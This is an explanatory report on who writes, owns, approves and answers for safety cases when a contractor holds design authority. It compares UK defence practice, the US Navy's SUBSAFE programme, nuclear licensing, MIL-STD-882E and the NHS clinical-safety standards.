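# Responsibility for the Safety Case When a Contractor Holds Design Authority

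## What a safety case is and who is involved in one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) must have one for its aircraft, ships and vehicles. An oil company makes the safety case for a platform it runs itself, but in military procurement the work is split between the government and a contractor. The government usually buys an armoured vehicle or an aircraft from a company that designed it, understands it far better than any official does and keeps the right to approve changes to it. Officials and officers then put people inside it and are accountable for the deaths if it fails. Public bodies that buy AI systems from the companies that train them are in a similar position. Several inquiries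 into accidents and troubled programmes have focused on how the two sides divided the work of writing, checking and accepting the safety case.

### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

The safety case for an army truck's brakes might make the top-level claim that they are safe when the truck carries up to ten tonnes on surfaced roads. An engineer would split this into smaller claims that someone can check: the loaded truck stops within a set distance, it can still stop after any single leak, and the brakes stay in that condition through years of service. The evidence is test-track measurements for the stopping distance, a failure analysis of the two hydraulic circuits for the leak, and workshop records for the years of service. The argument explains how the evidence supports the smaller claims and why those claims together show that the brakes are safe. It rests on assumptions, for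 instance that nobody loads more than ten tonnes and that drivers use a low gear on long descents.

Suppose the army bolts two tonnes of armour to the truck and still fills it with ten tonnes of stores. The measurements from the track are still correct, but they were taken on a lighter vehicle, so they no longer support the claim. The designer may not know that the armour was added, and the unit that fitted it may never have heard of the assumption.

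The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, uses aircrew as an example of how to word a claim so that evidence can support it. Logbooks and instructors' certificates can support the claim that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction from a qualified instructor. Nobody could prove the simpler claim that all aircrew are qualified, because training units routinely fly unqualified people. The manual also draws on Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, who held that a safety case needs evidence to support its argument and an argument to explain its evidence. Kelly observed that people writing safety cases often neglect the argument and concentrate on collecting evidence.

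Arguments also differ in strength. MOD's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the procedure for British project teams, ranks deduction highest, then induction, then expert judgement. An engineer who knows that the two brake circuits share no parts can deduce that a leak in one cannot empty the other. An engineer who expects good stops on the road after fifty good stops on a track is using induction. The procedure also gives more weight to direct evidence about the product than to evidence that the company followed a sound development process.

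The full evidence for a complex system can be vast, so decision-makers read a safety case report, which summarises the case at one point in time. MOD accepts that nobody can approve the whole body of evidence, and officials approve the report instead. Their approval therefore depends on the skill and candour of whoever chose what to put in the report.

### From Piper Alpha to military platforms

Until the 1970s, British workplace safety law was largely a collection of specific rules for particular industries, which legislators added to after accidents. A committee under Lord Robens began reviewing this approach in 1970, and its work led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. The Act set goals and left those who create a risk to work out how to meet them. It did not require safety cases, though nuclear operators already had to produce them under a 1965 licensing law.

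The requirement spread offshore after an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry and made 106 recommendations. The first, according to Thompson and Taylor (2018) in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, was that every operator should have to submit a safety case for each installation to the regulator. Cullen also saw the safety case as a way for the operator to show that it "demonstrates to itself" that its activities are safe. Regulations followed in 1992. Jon Hudson of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, wrote in *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* that after November 1995 it would be an offence to run an installation without a safety case that HSE had approved.

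Regulations of September 2002 placed a similar requirement on British military platforms, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an inquiry into the loss of a reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The idea did not fit them as well, because Cullen's operators ran the installations they made the case for, whereas a military commander uses equipment that somebody else designed. Airlines also use equipment designed by others, but in civil aviation the manufacturer, the maintenance organisation and the airline each make a separate safety argument for their own part of the work. The Military Aviation Authority thinks separate arguments work there because civil flying takes place in a stable and well-understood setting. It considers that military flying varies too much from one operation to the next and needs a single argument covering the aircraft, its people and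 its surroundings.

The benefit of safety cases is less certain than their wide adoption suggests. Sujan and colleagues (2016) note that the method is accepted in several industries, but that critics have blamed poor safety cases for a "tick-box" attitude that contributed to accidents, and that some studies found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory tool.

### Who knows what, and who decides what

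The design authority is the organisation that understands a design and has the right to approve changes to it. Its engineers know why a brake line runs where it does, which alternatives they rejected and how close a part operates to its limit. A buyer can get only some of this knowledge from the drawings.

"Design authority" means different things in different settings. In a defence contract it is usually a company, most often the one that produced the design. In the ships part of Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement organisation, it is a post. DE&S (2022) lists "System Design Authority" and "Platform Authority" among the jobs whose holders may give the organisation's final signature before a major system passes to its user. In nuclear power it is commonly a function inside the operating company, which has to know enough about the plant to control changes to it even though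 another firm designed the reactor. When a document says the design authority is content, the reader therefore has to find out whether that is the view of a supplier, an official or a plant's owner.

The prime contractor contracts with the buyer for the whole system and manages the subcontractors. It is often the design authority too, but a subcontractor may hold the design knowledge for an engine or a radio. The prime contractor's main expertise is in how the parts fit together. The White Book, MOD's handbook on system safety (MOD, 2018), requires suppliers to tell the customer about hazards in normal and abnormal operation, limits on use, and anything relevant to safety that they discover after the contract has ended. They must also warn a customer whose requirements are unlikely to produce a system as safe as it reasonably could be.

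On the government side, the procurement team writes the requirements and manages the contract. It knows what the forces asked for and what they agreed to pay for, and it decides what safety work to buy. Some members hold a letter of delegation, which names them and allows them to sign safety documents within stated limits. A team can do this work well only if it is an intelligent customer, a buyer with enough expertise of its own to specify, question and judge what a contractor supplies. MOD expects the team's safety manager to help it act as one, though the manager typically has no authority to make the decisions. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project team had failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage.

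The accountable person is the named official who answers for risk to life and judges whether it is acceptable. In UK defence, the person accountable for a system's operation is called a duty holder and normally belongs to the command that uses it. (In the offshore industry, the same term means the operating company.) A duty holder knows where the system will go, who will crew it and what military purpose might justify the danger, none of which a designer can decide. MOD accepts "not safe enough" as a legitimate conclusion of a safety case. If that is the conclusion, the duty holder decides whether to use the system anyway.

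That person has to find the risk both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. A risk is ALARP when any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. An employer may take cost into account, as Allison (1995) explains, but the greater the risk, the more the employer can reasonably be expected to spend. Suppose that an extra brake circuit would cost £100,000 across a fleet of trucks and would cut the expected number of deaths over the fleet's life from 0.3 to 0.1. Few people would call £100,000 grossly excessive for that, so the risk without the circuit is not ALARP. If the circuit cost £50 million, the risk without it could well be ALARP. A risk can be ALARP and still be too great to tolerate, in which case MOD requires the team to refer it to a much more senior level. Some legal requirements are also absolute and must be met whatever the cost.

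An independent assessor reviews a safety case that someone else produced. In UK defence, this is the independent safety auditor, who can say whether a report fairly represents the state of a project but cannot accept the risk on anyone's behalf. Similarly, HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005* states that the independent verifier has no duties under those regulations, and that the operator or owner must run an effective verification scheme.

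The regulator sets the rules and can refuse or withdraw permission to operate. The MOD creates most of the risk in its own activities and also regulates parts of them. It therefore keeps its regulators in a separate body, the Defence Safety Authority, so that the people who prepare a safety argument don't also declare it adequate. This separation doesn't give the regulator any more knowledge of the design. In lecture slides, Kelly (2011) listed "knowledge imbalance" among the problems of safety regulation, meaning that developers know more about their products than regulators do.

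### The gap between knowledge and accountability

Throughout the arrangement, the duty holder depends for evidence on the company that understands the design, although the duty holder is accountable for the design's use and that company is not. A duty holder who doubts the failure analysis of the brakes can ask for another, but the people best able to produce it are those who produced the original.

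A version of this problem also arises inside government. DE&S acknowledges that the person who signs for a whole ship or aircraft must sometimes rely on specialist data that the team probably lacks the expertise to assess. The signatory then has to check that the organisation behind the data has a robust safety management system, and that someone with a formal delegation has authorised the data. This is a sensible fallback, but it means trusting a process, and MOD's own procedure ranks evidence about process below evidence about the product. Off-the-shelf software is even harder to deal with, because design information may be incomplete or missing. The White Book advises working out what evidence the safety argument needs, gathering what exists, and being prepared to abandon the attempt if that evidence falls short.

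The contractor can argue that a system is safe to use within certain limits, but only the user can show that people are using it safely. MOD calls the link between the two a "safety handshake", in which the supplying side states the limits and assumptions, and the user keeps to them and reports problems. For the truck, the maker has to state the weight limit clearly and the army has to report the armour. MOD therefore does not want contractors to write safety cases without involving the people who will operate the equipment.

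### Four meanings of "responsible for the safety case"

HSE reviewed safety cases and found, among other faults, that it was not always clear who owned them. This is partly because "responsible" can mean writing the case, owning it, approving it or being liable for harm.

Writing a safety case means doing the analysis and building the argument. The buyer can contract out this work, and the MOD often does. Owning the case means keeping it complete and current and answering for its contents. Under the MOD's 2024 procedure, a named member of the project with delegated responsibility for safety keeps ultimate ownership whatever the contract terms, even if one contractor replaces another. In military aviation, by contrast, the senior official in charge of the programme owns the case during acquisition, and ownership passes to the duty holder before the aircraft enters service. For aircraft that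 the armed forces operate, both arrangements keep ownership inside government.

MOD uses a different verb for each kind of approval. Someone who agrees a report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly represents the situation. Someone who endorses it asserts that it meets policy and good practice. Only someone who authorises it also accepts responsibility by signing. A document may therefore have five signatories, only one of whom has accepted responsibility. Approval by a regulator does not relieve the project of its responsibility.

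The law determines liability, and MOD warns that contracts cannot alter or remove anyone's legal duties. A company that designs, makes, imports or supplies equipment keeps its obligations under section 6 of the 1974 Act. If the overloaded truck fails to stop and kills someone, it will matter who wrote the safety case and who approved it, but that will not decide who is at fault. A court would have to consider whether the maker designed and tested the brakes properly and passed on the weight limit, and whether the army kept to that limit.

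## Deciding who writes, owns and approves the safety case

An official planning a purchase can give the writing, ownership and approval of a safety case to different organisations, and can copy one of several models already in use. In UK defence, a contractor often writes the case and a government official owns it. The US Navy keeps more of the engineering judgement about its submarines inside government. Nuclear regulators require the company that runs a plant to own the case. The US Department of Defense concentrates on which official accepts the remaining risk, and the English health service expects one case from the supplier and another from the hospital. The models differ most in how much the buyer has to know about the design.

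### The US Navy's submarines

On 10 April 1963 the USS Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the vessel. They found 14% substandard. If the same proportion of the untested joints were substandard, the submarine had more than 400 such joints in total. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine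 up.

Bryant (2018), in *Declassify the Thresher Data*, disputes part of this account and argues that burst piping was probably not the underlying cause. The Navy founded SUBSAFE in June 1963 without waiting for certainty about the cause. The programme aims to keep the sea out of a submarine and to make sure that the crew can recover if water gets in. It covers only the structures and equipment that serve those aims. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, so a SUBSAFE certificate supports a much narrower claim than "this submarine is safe".

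Certification starts with the contract, which obliges the shipyard to meet the SUBSAFE requirements for design, material, fabrication and testing. As the yard works, it builds up what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which includes weld forms, pressure-test results and approved departures from the specification, signed by the worker who certifies that the job met the requirements. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy cannot certify work that lacks such evidence, however skilled the workers and however good the result. This harsh rule means that a reviewer who never saw a weld does not have to rely on the yard's assurance that it is sound.

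The Navy assigns a supervising authority to each contractor, and that authority and the contractor both make formal statements of compliance. Auditors then check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment. A Navy programme manager uses a checklist to gather the documents and presents them to a senior certifying official, who for a new submarine is the executive in charge of all submarine programmes. Two other people must be present and agree. One represents the technical authority, the engineers who set the requirements and decide whether to allow departures from them. The other comes from the safety and quality office, which runs the audits. Either of them or the programme manager can stop the process until someone resolves the problem. If the official certifies the submarine, it goes to sea for trials, and a second review follows before the Navy allows unrestricted operations.

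The programme manager, the technical authority and the safety office are organisationally independent. A programme manager who is late and over budget can't waive a requirement, because that decision belongs to engineers who aren't responsible for the schedule. Controls continue after the submarine enters service. Anyone who works on certified equipment has to sign for the work and the retest, and the Navy repeats certain inspections throughout the submarine's life to show that age has not weakened it.

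Sullivan did not call the certification package a safety case, and it differs from a British safety case. The signed records show only that the yard built what the Navy specified. Whether the specification was right depends on the competence of the technical authority. The shipyards hold much of the detailed design knowledge, but the Navy employs enough specialists to write the requirements and to judge contractors' requests to depart from them.

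The loss record is impressive. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to Sullivan's testimony in October 2003 it lost one, the USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion had no SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan thought the programme would not have prevented the loss. These figures come from a senior official of the programme, and submarines, training and navigation also changed over the two periods, so the whole improvement cannot be attributed to SUBSAFE. Some further support comes from a volunteer team's study of records that the Navy began releasing in 2020 after a lawsuit. An article on the team's work, published by the U.S. Naval Institute, says that SUBSAFE could have prevented the loss of Thresher.

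Success also weakened the programme for a time. In the mid-1980s, after audits found discrepancies and several components had problems, the Navy's chief engineer set up a senior review group. It found that past success had made people complacent and that they had begun treating standards as goals. No certified submarine sank in those years, so anyone judging SUBSAFE by its losses would have missed the decline.

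The arrangement also needs many engineers. In 1998, the command responsible for the Navy's ships faced downsizing and an ageing workforce. It then hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of only 300. Sullivan still worried that it would soon be unable to give submarine programmes adequate technical support.

### Nuclear plants: the operator keeps the knowledge

A company that runs a nuclear power station has usually bought the reactor from a vendor and will operate it for forty years or more. In that time, several generations of staff will pass through the plant, and some of the firms that designed it may disappear. The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group addressed this problem in *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (2003), which engineers usually call INSAG-19.

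When a plant starts up, its designers hand over safety documentation, design manuals and other records. The IAEA group warned that this transfer is never complete, because much of the specialised knowledge stays with the designers. It recommended that the operator set up a design authority inside its own organisation, with formal access to the underlying design knowledge and the power to reject any change that would damage the design's integrity. Where the operator lacks detailed expertise, such as in steam generators, it can appoint the original supplier as a "responsible designer". Unlike an ordinary subcontractor, a responsible designer has a formal duty to maintain its knowledge of that part of the plant. The operator cannot hand over responsibility for the design as a whole, and it must know enough to understand the designer's work and how it affects the rest of the plant.

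The advisory group had practical reasons for putting the design authority in the operating company. In most countries the law makes the licence holder alone liable for damage from an accident. Each plant also tends to be a one-off combination of reactor, turbines and site, often designed by a consortium formed for that project, so only the operator has a view of the whole. Aviation works differently because a manufacturer sells many copies of one aircraft and holds the regulator's approval for the type. The group expected standard reactor designs, licensed in many countries, to move the nuclear industry closer to the aviation model.

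Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has built INSAG-19 into its guidance for inspectors. Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the operator's design authority should be independent of the people who run the plant and should report to the board. It approves or rejects design changes and can recommend that the plant stop operating. The operations staff, who are directly responsible for safety, should own the safety case. The design authority does not normally own it, but may do so for a new plant until an operations team exists.

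An operator may hire contractors to write the safety case, and many do. According to ONR's *Safety cases*, the owner must still understand the argument, its assumptions and the resulting operating limits, and must be able to act on work others have produced. The case should also disclose any use of artificial intelligence in writing or analysis. According to ONR's *LC 14*, the operator may need people who neither wrote the case nor run the plant to assess the most safety-significant documents, and its nuclear safety committee should then consider the result.

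Installation of the reactor vessel at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, shows how several organisations can stop the work. Framatome made the vessel, but NNB GenCo, the licence holder, decided when to release it from the factory and set its own hold point on moving it from its store on site. NNB GenCo then needed the regulator's consent to begin installation. ONR (2025) examined the evidence for the vessel's strength, the readiness of the site and how well NNB GenCo judged its own readiness, so the company could not simply pass on Framatome's assurances.

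Even so, the operator's independence from the vendor has limits. ONR's list of what a design authority should know includes the reasons for the design, the research behind it and the assumptions about how the plant will run. The design authority should also be able to reproduce the design calculations. ONR acknowledges in a note to the list that the operator will normally achieve this through a close contract with the responsible designer. A speaker at a 2014 symposium of INCOSE, the systems engineering body, asked how an owner that is unlikely to be capable of designing the plant can approve a new design by a company that is. INSAG-19 requires the operator to know enough to understand the designer's results, which is more realistic for routine changes than for a new design.

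Reactor vendors and other companies in the industry have argued for giving the designer a larger role. A working group of their trade body, the World Nuclear Association, compared nuclear power with aviation and concluded that making every utility a design authority "could be both impractical and expensive" (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear plant design needs blue sky approach*, 2013). Without a continuing role for the vendor, reactors of the same model become less alike as operators modify them. The working group's example was the emergency venting system on reactors of the type at Fukushima Daiichi, which individual operators had improved according to their own preferences. The group had a commercial interest in more work for vendors, but the differences it described are a real problem because they make lessons from one plant harder to apply to others.

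British military nuclear sites are an exception. For submarine reactors and nuclear warheads, the design authority is a body outside the site operator, working under contract to the MOD, and the operator must co-operate with it intelligently. A shipyard that holds a nuclear licence may therefore have to show that its work on a reactor is safe even though it is not the reactor's design authority.

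### The US Department of Defense: officials accept the remaining risk

The current American military standard for system safety, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012), concentrates on individual hazards and on who accepts the risk that remains after the engineers have done what they can. Its latest text dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide for procurement staff. The standard was still in use in May 2026, when the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for a test complex, cited it. According to slides from a 2024 meeting of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, the standard has 62 gaps and the Air Force will draft a replacement, revision F, if the services approve.

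The contractor identifies hazards, tries to design them out, and rates each one that remains for severity and probability. "Catastrophic" severity includes death and permanent total disability, while a "negligible" mishap would not cause anyone to miss a day's work. A matrix then converts the two ratings into a level of risk.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
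| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Someone in government has to accept each risk before it exposes people to harm. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), the previous revision, already required this, and a separate policy, DoD Instruction 5000.02, set out who could accept risks. In the instruction's 2015 version, the top procurement official of the Army, Navy or Air Force accepted high risks. A programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, accepted serious risks, and the individual programme's manager accepted medium and low ones. A user representative also had to agree before anyone accepted a high or serious risk. Any of these officials can delay the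 system by refusing to sign.

A major benefit of this arrangement is that someone senior enough to delay the programme or pay for a redesign should hear about a dangerous flaw. It also leaves a record of who knew about the flaw and decided to go ahead. Commanders sometimes have good reasons to accept a danger that no civilian regulator would allow, and the standard lets them do so openly.

The weak point in letting the level of risk determine who can accept it is that the level depends on the contractor's estimate of probability. Suppose an army truck's brakes could fail and kill the driver. If the contractor rates the failure "occasional", the risk is high and goes to the top procurement official. If the rating is "remote", the risk is serious and goes one level down. If it is "improbable", the risk is medium, and the programme manager, who has a budget and a delivery date to protect, can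 accept it alone. An optimistic estimate therefore both understates the danger and changes who can accept it. If the government has no engineers who can challenge the estimate, the contractor in effect chooses who signs.

The matrix also does not distinguish between an accident that kills one driver and one that kills two hundred passengers. Because officials accept risks hazard by hazard, a system could carry fifty medium risks without a senior official judging the total. A safety case is meant to address that total. The nearest equivalent in MIL-STD-882E is a safety assessment report, in which the contractor evaluates the system's hazards before testing or use. The government receives this report only if it orders it. If a contract cites the standard without naming specific tasks, only the definitions and general requirements bind the contractor.

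Software fits the matrix badly because nobody can give a convincing probability for a possible design error in the code. MIL-STD-882E therefore combines the severity of the possible accident with the degree of control the software has over the hazard, and uses the result to set how much analysis and testing the software needs. More generally, *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) criticises the standard for defining few specific mitigation strategies for each level of risk. Two contractors could both comply while doing very different amounts of work.

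### Digital systems in the NHS: one case from the maker, one from the user

Two English standards divide the safety work on health IT systems according to what each party knows. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the hospitals, general practices and care providers that use the systems. Suppose a hospital buys prescribing software that lists two medicines with similar names next to each other. The manufacturer can find that hazard by studying its own design, but only the hospital knows that nurses on one ward share a terminal and that the network often fails during the evening drug round.

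The manufacturer and the hospital each appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case report. The hospital starts from the manufacturer's report and adds the hazards of its own wards and working methods. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains that organisations deploying these systems cannot rely on the manufacturer's compliance with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The manufacturer can hold back a release and the hospital can refuse to switch it on, but the standards do not require an outside regulator to approve either safety case first.

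The legal status of DCB0129 and DCB0160 is changing. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the standards date from 2009 and the current versions from 2018. Parliament has since strengthened the law behind such standards. Since July 2025, a duty to comply with them has replaced a duty to "have regard to" them, and since February 2026 it has been possible to extend the duty to comply to IT suppliers. Neither change has yet affected the 2018 versions, so health bodies still need only have regard to them. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, a guide for developers, nevertheless describes compliance as legally required. NHS England's public consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026.

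Buyers can impose the obligation through procurement without waiting for new legislation. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2026), a purchasing standard in effect since July 2026, makes clinical safety mandatory for suppliers and has purchasers take part in managing the risk.

Enforcement has been poor. NHS England held eleven focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists between January and July 2025. All of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory, and they consistently judged the existing ways of ensuring compliance insufficient. In January 2025 a council of clinical safety officers had warned that healthcare organisations' past failure to follow the standards could put patients at risk, according to a news summary on Mediformatica's *DCB0160 standard*. People who attend focus groups on safety standards probably care about safety more than most, so their support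 for mandatory standards is unsurprising, but their doubts about compliance are stronger evidence because many of them do this work themselves.

With two cases, a hazard that depends on both the software and the ward can be missing from each case even when everyone complies, because each side may assume that the other has dealt with it. The focus groups found that the standards do not adequately cover interactions between complex systems, collaboration across organisations, or the governance of artificial intelligence. Manufacturers now release small, frequent software updates. Each update can undermine an assumption in the hospital's case, and a small clinic may have nobody with time to check. When a product is popular, hundreds of organisations have to repeat much of the same analysis.

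### Which arrangement suits which buyer

| Arrangement | Who holds the design knowledge | Who writes the case | Who can stop the system | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBSAFE | Shipyards, with Navy engineers who set requirements | Contractors supply the records and a Navy manager assembles them | Programme manager, technical authority, safety office or certifying official | Engineers outside the programme can refuse | Needs a large permanent engineering staff |
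| Nuclear licensing | Operator's design authority, with the vendor as responsible designer | Operator, often with contractors | Operator or regulator | Knowledge can outlast the vendor | Expensive, and plants of the same model drift apart |
| MIL-STD-882E | Mainly the contractor | Contractor analyses each hazard | The official whose rank matches the risk | Grave risks reach senior people | Contractor's estimates influence who signs |
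| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Manufacturer knows the product, and the user knows the setting | Each writes its own | Manufacturer before release, user before switching on | Each side covers what it knows | Gaps between the cases and weak enforcement |

SUBSAFE suits a government that buys the same kind of platform for decades and can keep engineers employed between designs. A ministry that buys a few dozen vehicles once in a generation would struggle to keep such engineers, and giving an official the title of technical authority would not replace them. Nuclear licensing makes sense for a small number of long-lived installations where an accident could be catastrophic and the operator can afford the designer's continued support. It works less well when the vendor sells identical copies to many owners and only the vendor sees problems across the whole fleet.

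The Department of Defense's graded signatures are useful where officials buy many different systems and military need may justify some danger. The government then needs a few specialists with the time and authority to challenge the contractor's ratings, which takes fewer people than SUBSAFE does. Separate cases better suit a common product that many organisations use in different settings, provided someone compares the assumptions in the two cases and can penalise a party that doesn't write one.

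A buyer can also combine these arrangements. An official with a small engineering staff could require one safety case from the supplier and another from the user, let only a senior signatory accept the most serious risks, and adopt the Navy's rule that an engineer outside the programme can stop approval. The buyer would still have to pay the designer for access to its knowledge after delivery, as nuclear operators do.

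## Writing the division into a defence contract

A British official who wants a contractor to write the safety case while government keeps the decision about risk will normally start from Defence Standard 00-056, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). Part 1, at Issue 8, sets the requirements, and Part 2 gives guidance on meeting them. The standard covers anything from a pump to a warship, services such as air-to-air refuelling, and off-the-shelf goods as well as new designs. It binds a company only when a contract invokes it. Issue 8 changed every "should" in the requirements to "shall", which leaves contractors less room to treat them as advice.

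The standard places duties on contractors but cannot place any on the MOD. If a contractor needs something from the MOD, such as records of how the army uses a vehicle, the contract has to require the MOD to provide it.

### Scope of supply and scope of analysis

The scope of supply lists what the company will hand over, including equipment, services and documents. The scope of analysis is the part of the system and its use that the MOD pays the company to analyse for safety. The two scopes often differ. The standard has three levels of analysis.

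Suppose a company supplies an army truck. Under a full scope, it analyses the whole truck, its connections to other equipment such as the army's radios, and supporting material such as operating procedures. This suits a company that knows enough about the truck's future use to do everything except accept the risk. Under an enhanced scope, it also analyses things it does not supply, such as an old trailer the truck will tow. Under a reduced scope, it analyses only some parts or aspects of the truck, perhaps its maintenance, and another firm assesses the whole.

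The right level depends on what the company can know. The Ministry of Defence's example in Part 2 is an off-the-shelf winch. The maker knows the load limit, the ways the winch can jam and the danger of trapped hands, but it may not know that a ship will use the winch to lower a lifeboat. The maker therefore describes the hazards and limits, and whoever writes the safety case for the lifeboat system decides whether the winch needs a guard. The maker is not at fault for leaving the lifeboat out of its analysis, but the buyer has a problem if no other contract covers it. An official who places several contracts has to compare their scopes of analysis and look for anything that none of them includes.

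The MOD states the level it expects when it invites tenders. It may have to amend the contract if it later finds that the company knows less about the system's use than the MOD had assumed.

### Settling the terms at tender

The official then adapts the standard to the purchase, a step the MOD calls tailoring. The MOD can replace a clause with another way of meeting the same aim, accept partial compliance, waive the clause or add a new one. Bidders may propose changes, but only the MOD can approve them. Each bidder returns a compliance matrix showing, for each clause, whether it will comply fully, partly or by other means, or seek a waiver, and why. The matrix becomes part of the contract, so the contractor needs the MOD's agreement to depart from it later.

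The Ministry of Defence's template marks each clause as mandatory, partially tailorable or tailorable, although a strong enough reason can justify changing even a mandatory one. The mandatory clauses require the contractor to keep records from which others could repeat its analysis, and to state its assumptions in its reports. But the MOD can tailor the clauses that require the contractor to record the assumptions and calculations behind each risk estimate, to provide diverse evidence, and to show that its arguments are sound. The chapter on monitoring equipment in service applies only if the MOD also buys support. An official trying to cut costs could remove several of these clauses, each for a plausible reason, and later find that nobody has a clear duty to explain where a number came from.

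Each bidder also drafts a safety management plan, which sets out who will do which safety work, when and with what methods, how the contractor will oversee its subcontractors, and who has authority to accept each level of risk. The draft is often incomplete because the bidder has not chosen every subcontractor or examined the equipment that the government will provide. The contractor and the MOD formalise the plan when they sign the contract, and must agree it before any safety work starts. The MOD expects the contractor to update it about once a year.

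Tendering is also the time to find out what safety data a bidder cannot or will not disclose. Foreign export controls and intellectual property rights can restrict access to the data, and for an existing product it may never have existed. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), its policy on equipment safety, advises resolving such problems before choosing the supplier. It also advises officials to plan early the safety argument they hope to make once the system is in service, and to consider it when choosing a supplier. If the argument depends on failure data that one bidder refuses to release, officials can choose another bidder only until the MOD signs the contract.

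### The safety committee and the subcontractors

The safety committee is the main place where the two sides combine the contractor's knowledge of the design with the MOD's knowledge of operations. The MOD normally sets up the committee before it invites tenders. The contractor has to take part and let the committee see the information set, which is all the safety-relevant data it produces. If the MOD appoints an independent auditor, the auditor also gets reasonable access.

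The committee reviews and endorses safety work, but it does not accept risk for the accountable person. The committee also depends on people being open about problems. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges that a contract cannot enforce a good safety culture, so the standard encourages one but does not require it.

A prime contractor has to make sure the relevant requirements reach every firm in its supply chain. It tells each subcontractor what to do and what to deliver, and arranges audits of their work. Under the Ministry of Defence's *SMP10. Safety Requirements and Contracts* (2022), guidance for procurement teams, the prime contractor answers to the MOD for its subcontractors' work. If a valve maker supplies bad failure data for the truck's brakes, the truck company must answer for the error. The company's safety case report also has to distinguish information from its own suppliers from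 information provided by the MOD, because the company is responsible for managing only the former.

This gives the MOD one company to hold to account, but it can put the person who understands the valve two contracts away from the official who needs an answer. The MOD suggests inviting important subcontractors to the main safety committee or setting up a working group with them.

### Who may judge the risk

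Even under an enhanced scope, the contractor's work does not include accepting the risk. Only an accountable person can judge that a risk is ALARP and tolerable. The contractor must still apply the ALARP principle during design. It tries to eliminate a hazard before relying on barriers, procedures or protective clothing, and it records evidence that each measure works. For example, it can report what another brake circuit would cost and how many accidents it would prevent, but the accountable official decides whether the cost is grossly disproportionate.

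A supplier cannot make this judgement, partly because it sees only some of the dangers a soldier faces. HSE's published limits on an individual's risk cover a whole working year, as the Ministry of Defence reminds its procurement teams, and apply to all sources of fatal risk combined. A soldier who drives the truck may also handle ammunition and travel by helicopter, so the truck company cannot know how much of that soldier's yearly limit the truck may use up.

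For every system the standard covers, an official nominated by the MOD remains responsible and accountable for the risk to life. A contract can give a company nearly all the work of managing the risk, but it cannot transfer that accountability. The company keeps its own legal duties and cannot claim the Crown's immunity from prosecution, so both the MOD and the company may be held accountable for the same death.

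Keeping accountability in government does little good if the official signs whatever the contractor provides. The official needs documents with enough information to justify refusing to sign.

### What the contractor writes and what the buyer receives

The standard distinguishes the complete record from the argument drawn from it, and both from the summaries that officials and commanders read.

| Document | Contents | Main readers | Does the buyer receive it? |
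|---|---|---|---|
| Information set | All safety-relevant data, including designs, analyses, test results and assumptions | Engineers, safety committee and auditors | The MOD can see it, but usually receives only selected parts |
| Safety case | The full argument and its evidence, drawn from the information set | People who need to examine or maintain the argument | Only if the contract provides for it |
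| Safety case report | A summary of the safety case at one point in time | Officials accountable for the purchase | Yes, unless the contract states otherwise |
| Information set safety summary | Hazards, failure modes, assumptions and limits that matter when joining the product to something else | Integrators and operators | Yes, unless the contract states otherwise |
| Command summary | Operating limits, main risks, assumptions and emergency responses | Commanders and managers who use the system | When the contract or the accountable person calls for it |

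The safety case covers only hazards whose risk the contractor can assess within its scope of analysis. The information set also covers failures whose consequences depend on how someone else uses the product. The winch maker can record that the drum may lock, but it cannot calculate the risk to people in a lifeboat it knows nothing about. The safety summary passes that information to the integrator and must include hazards that the contractor rated as low and left out of its safety case report, because a minor fault in one use can be serious in another.

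The buyer may pay for a safety case but receive only a report on it. This can be adequate while the original contractor supports the equipment and officials can inspect the evidence. But if the Ministry of Defence (MOD) wants a different company to take over, that company will need the case itself. The MOD warns that the contract must explicitly provide for its delivery. Otherwise, officials will have to negotiate for it with a company that is about to lose the support work.

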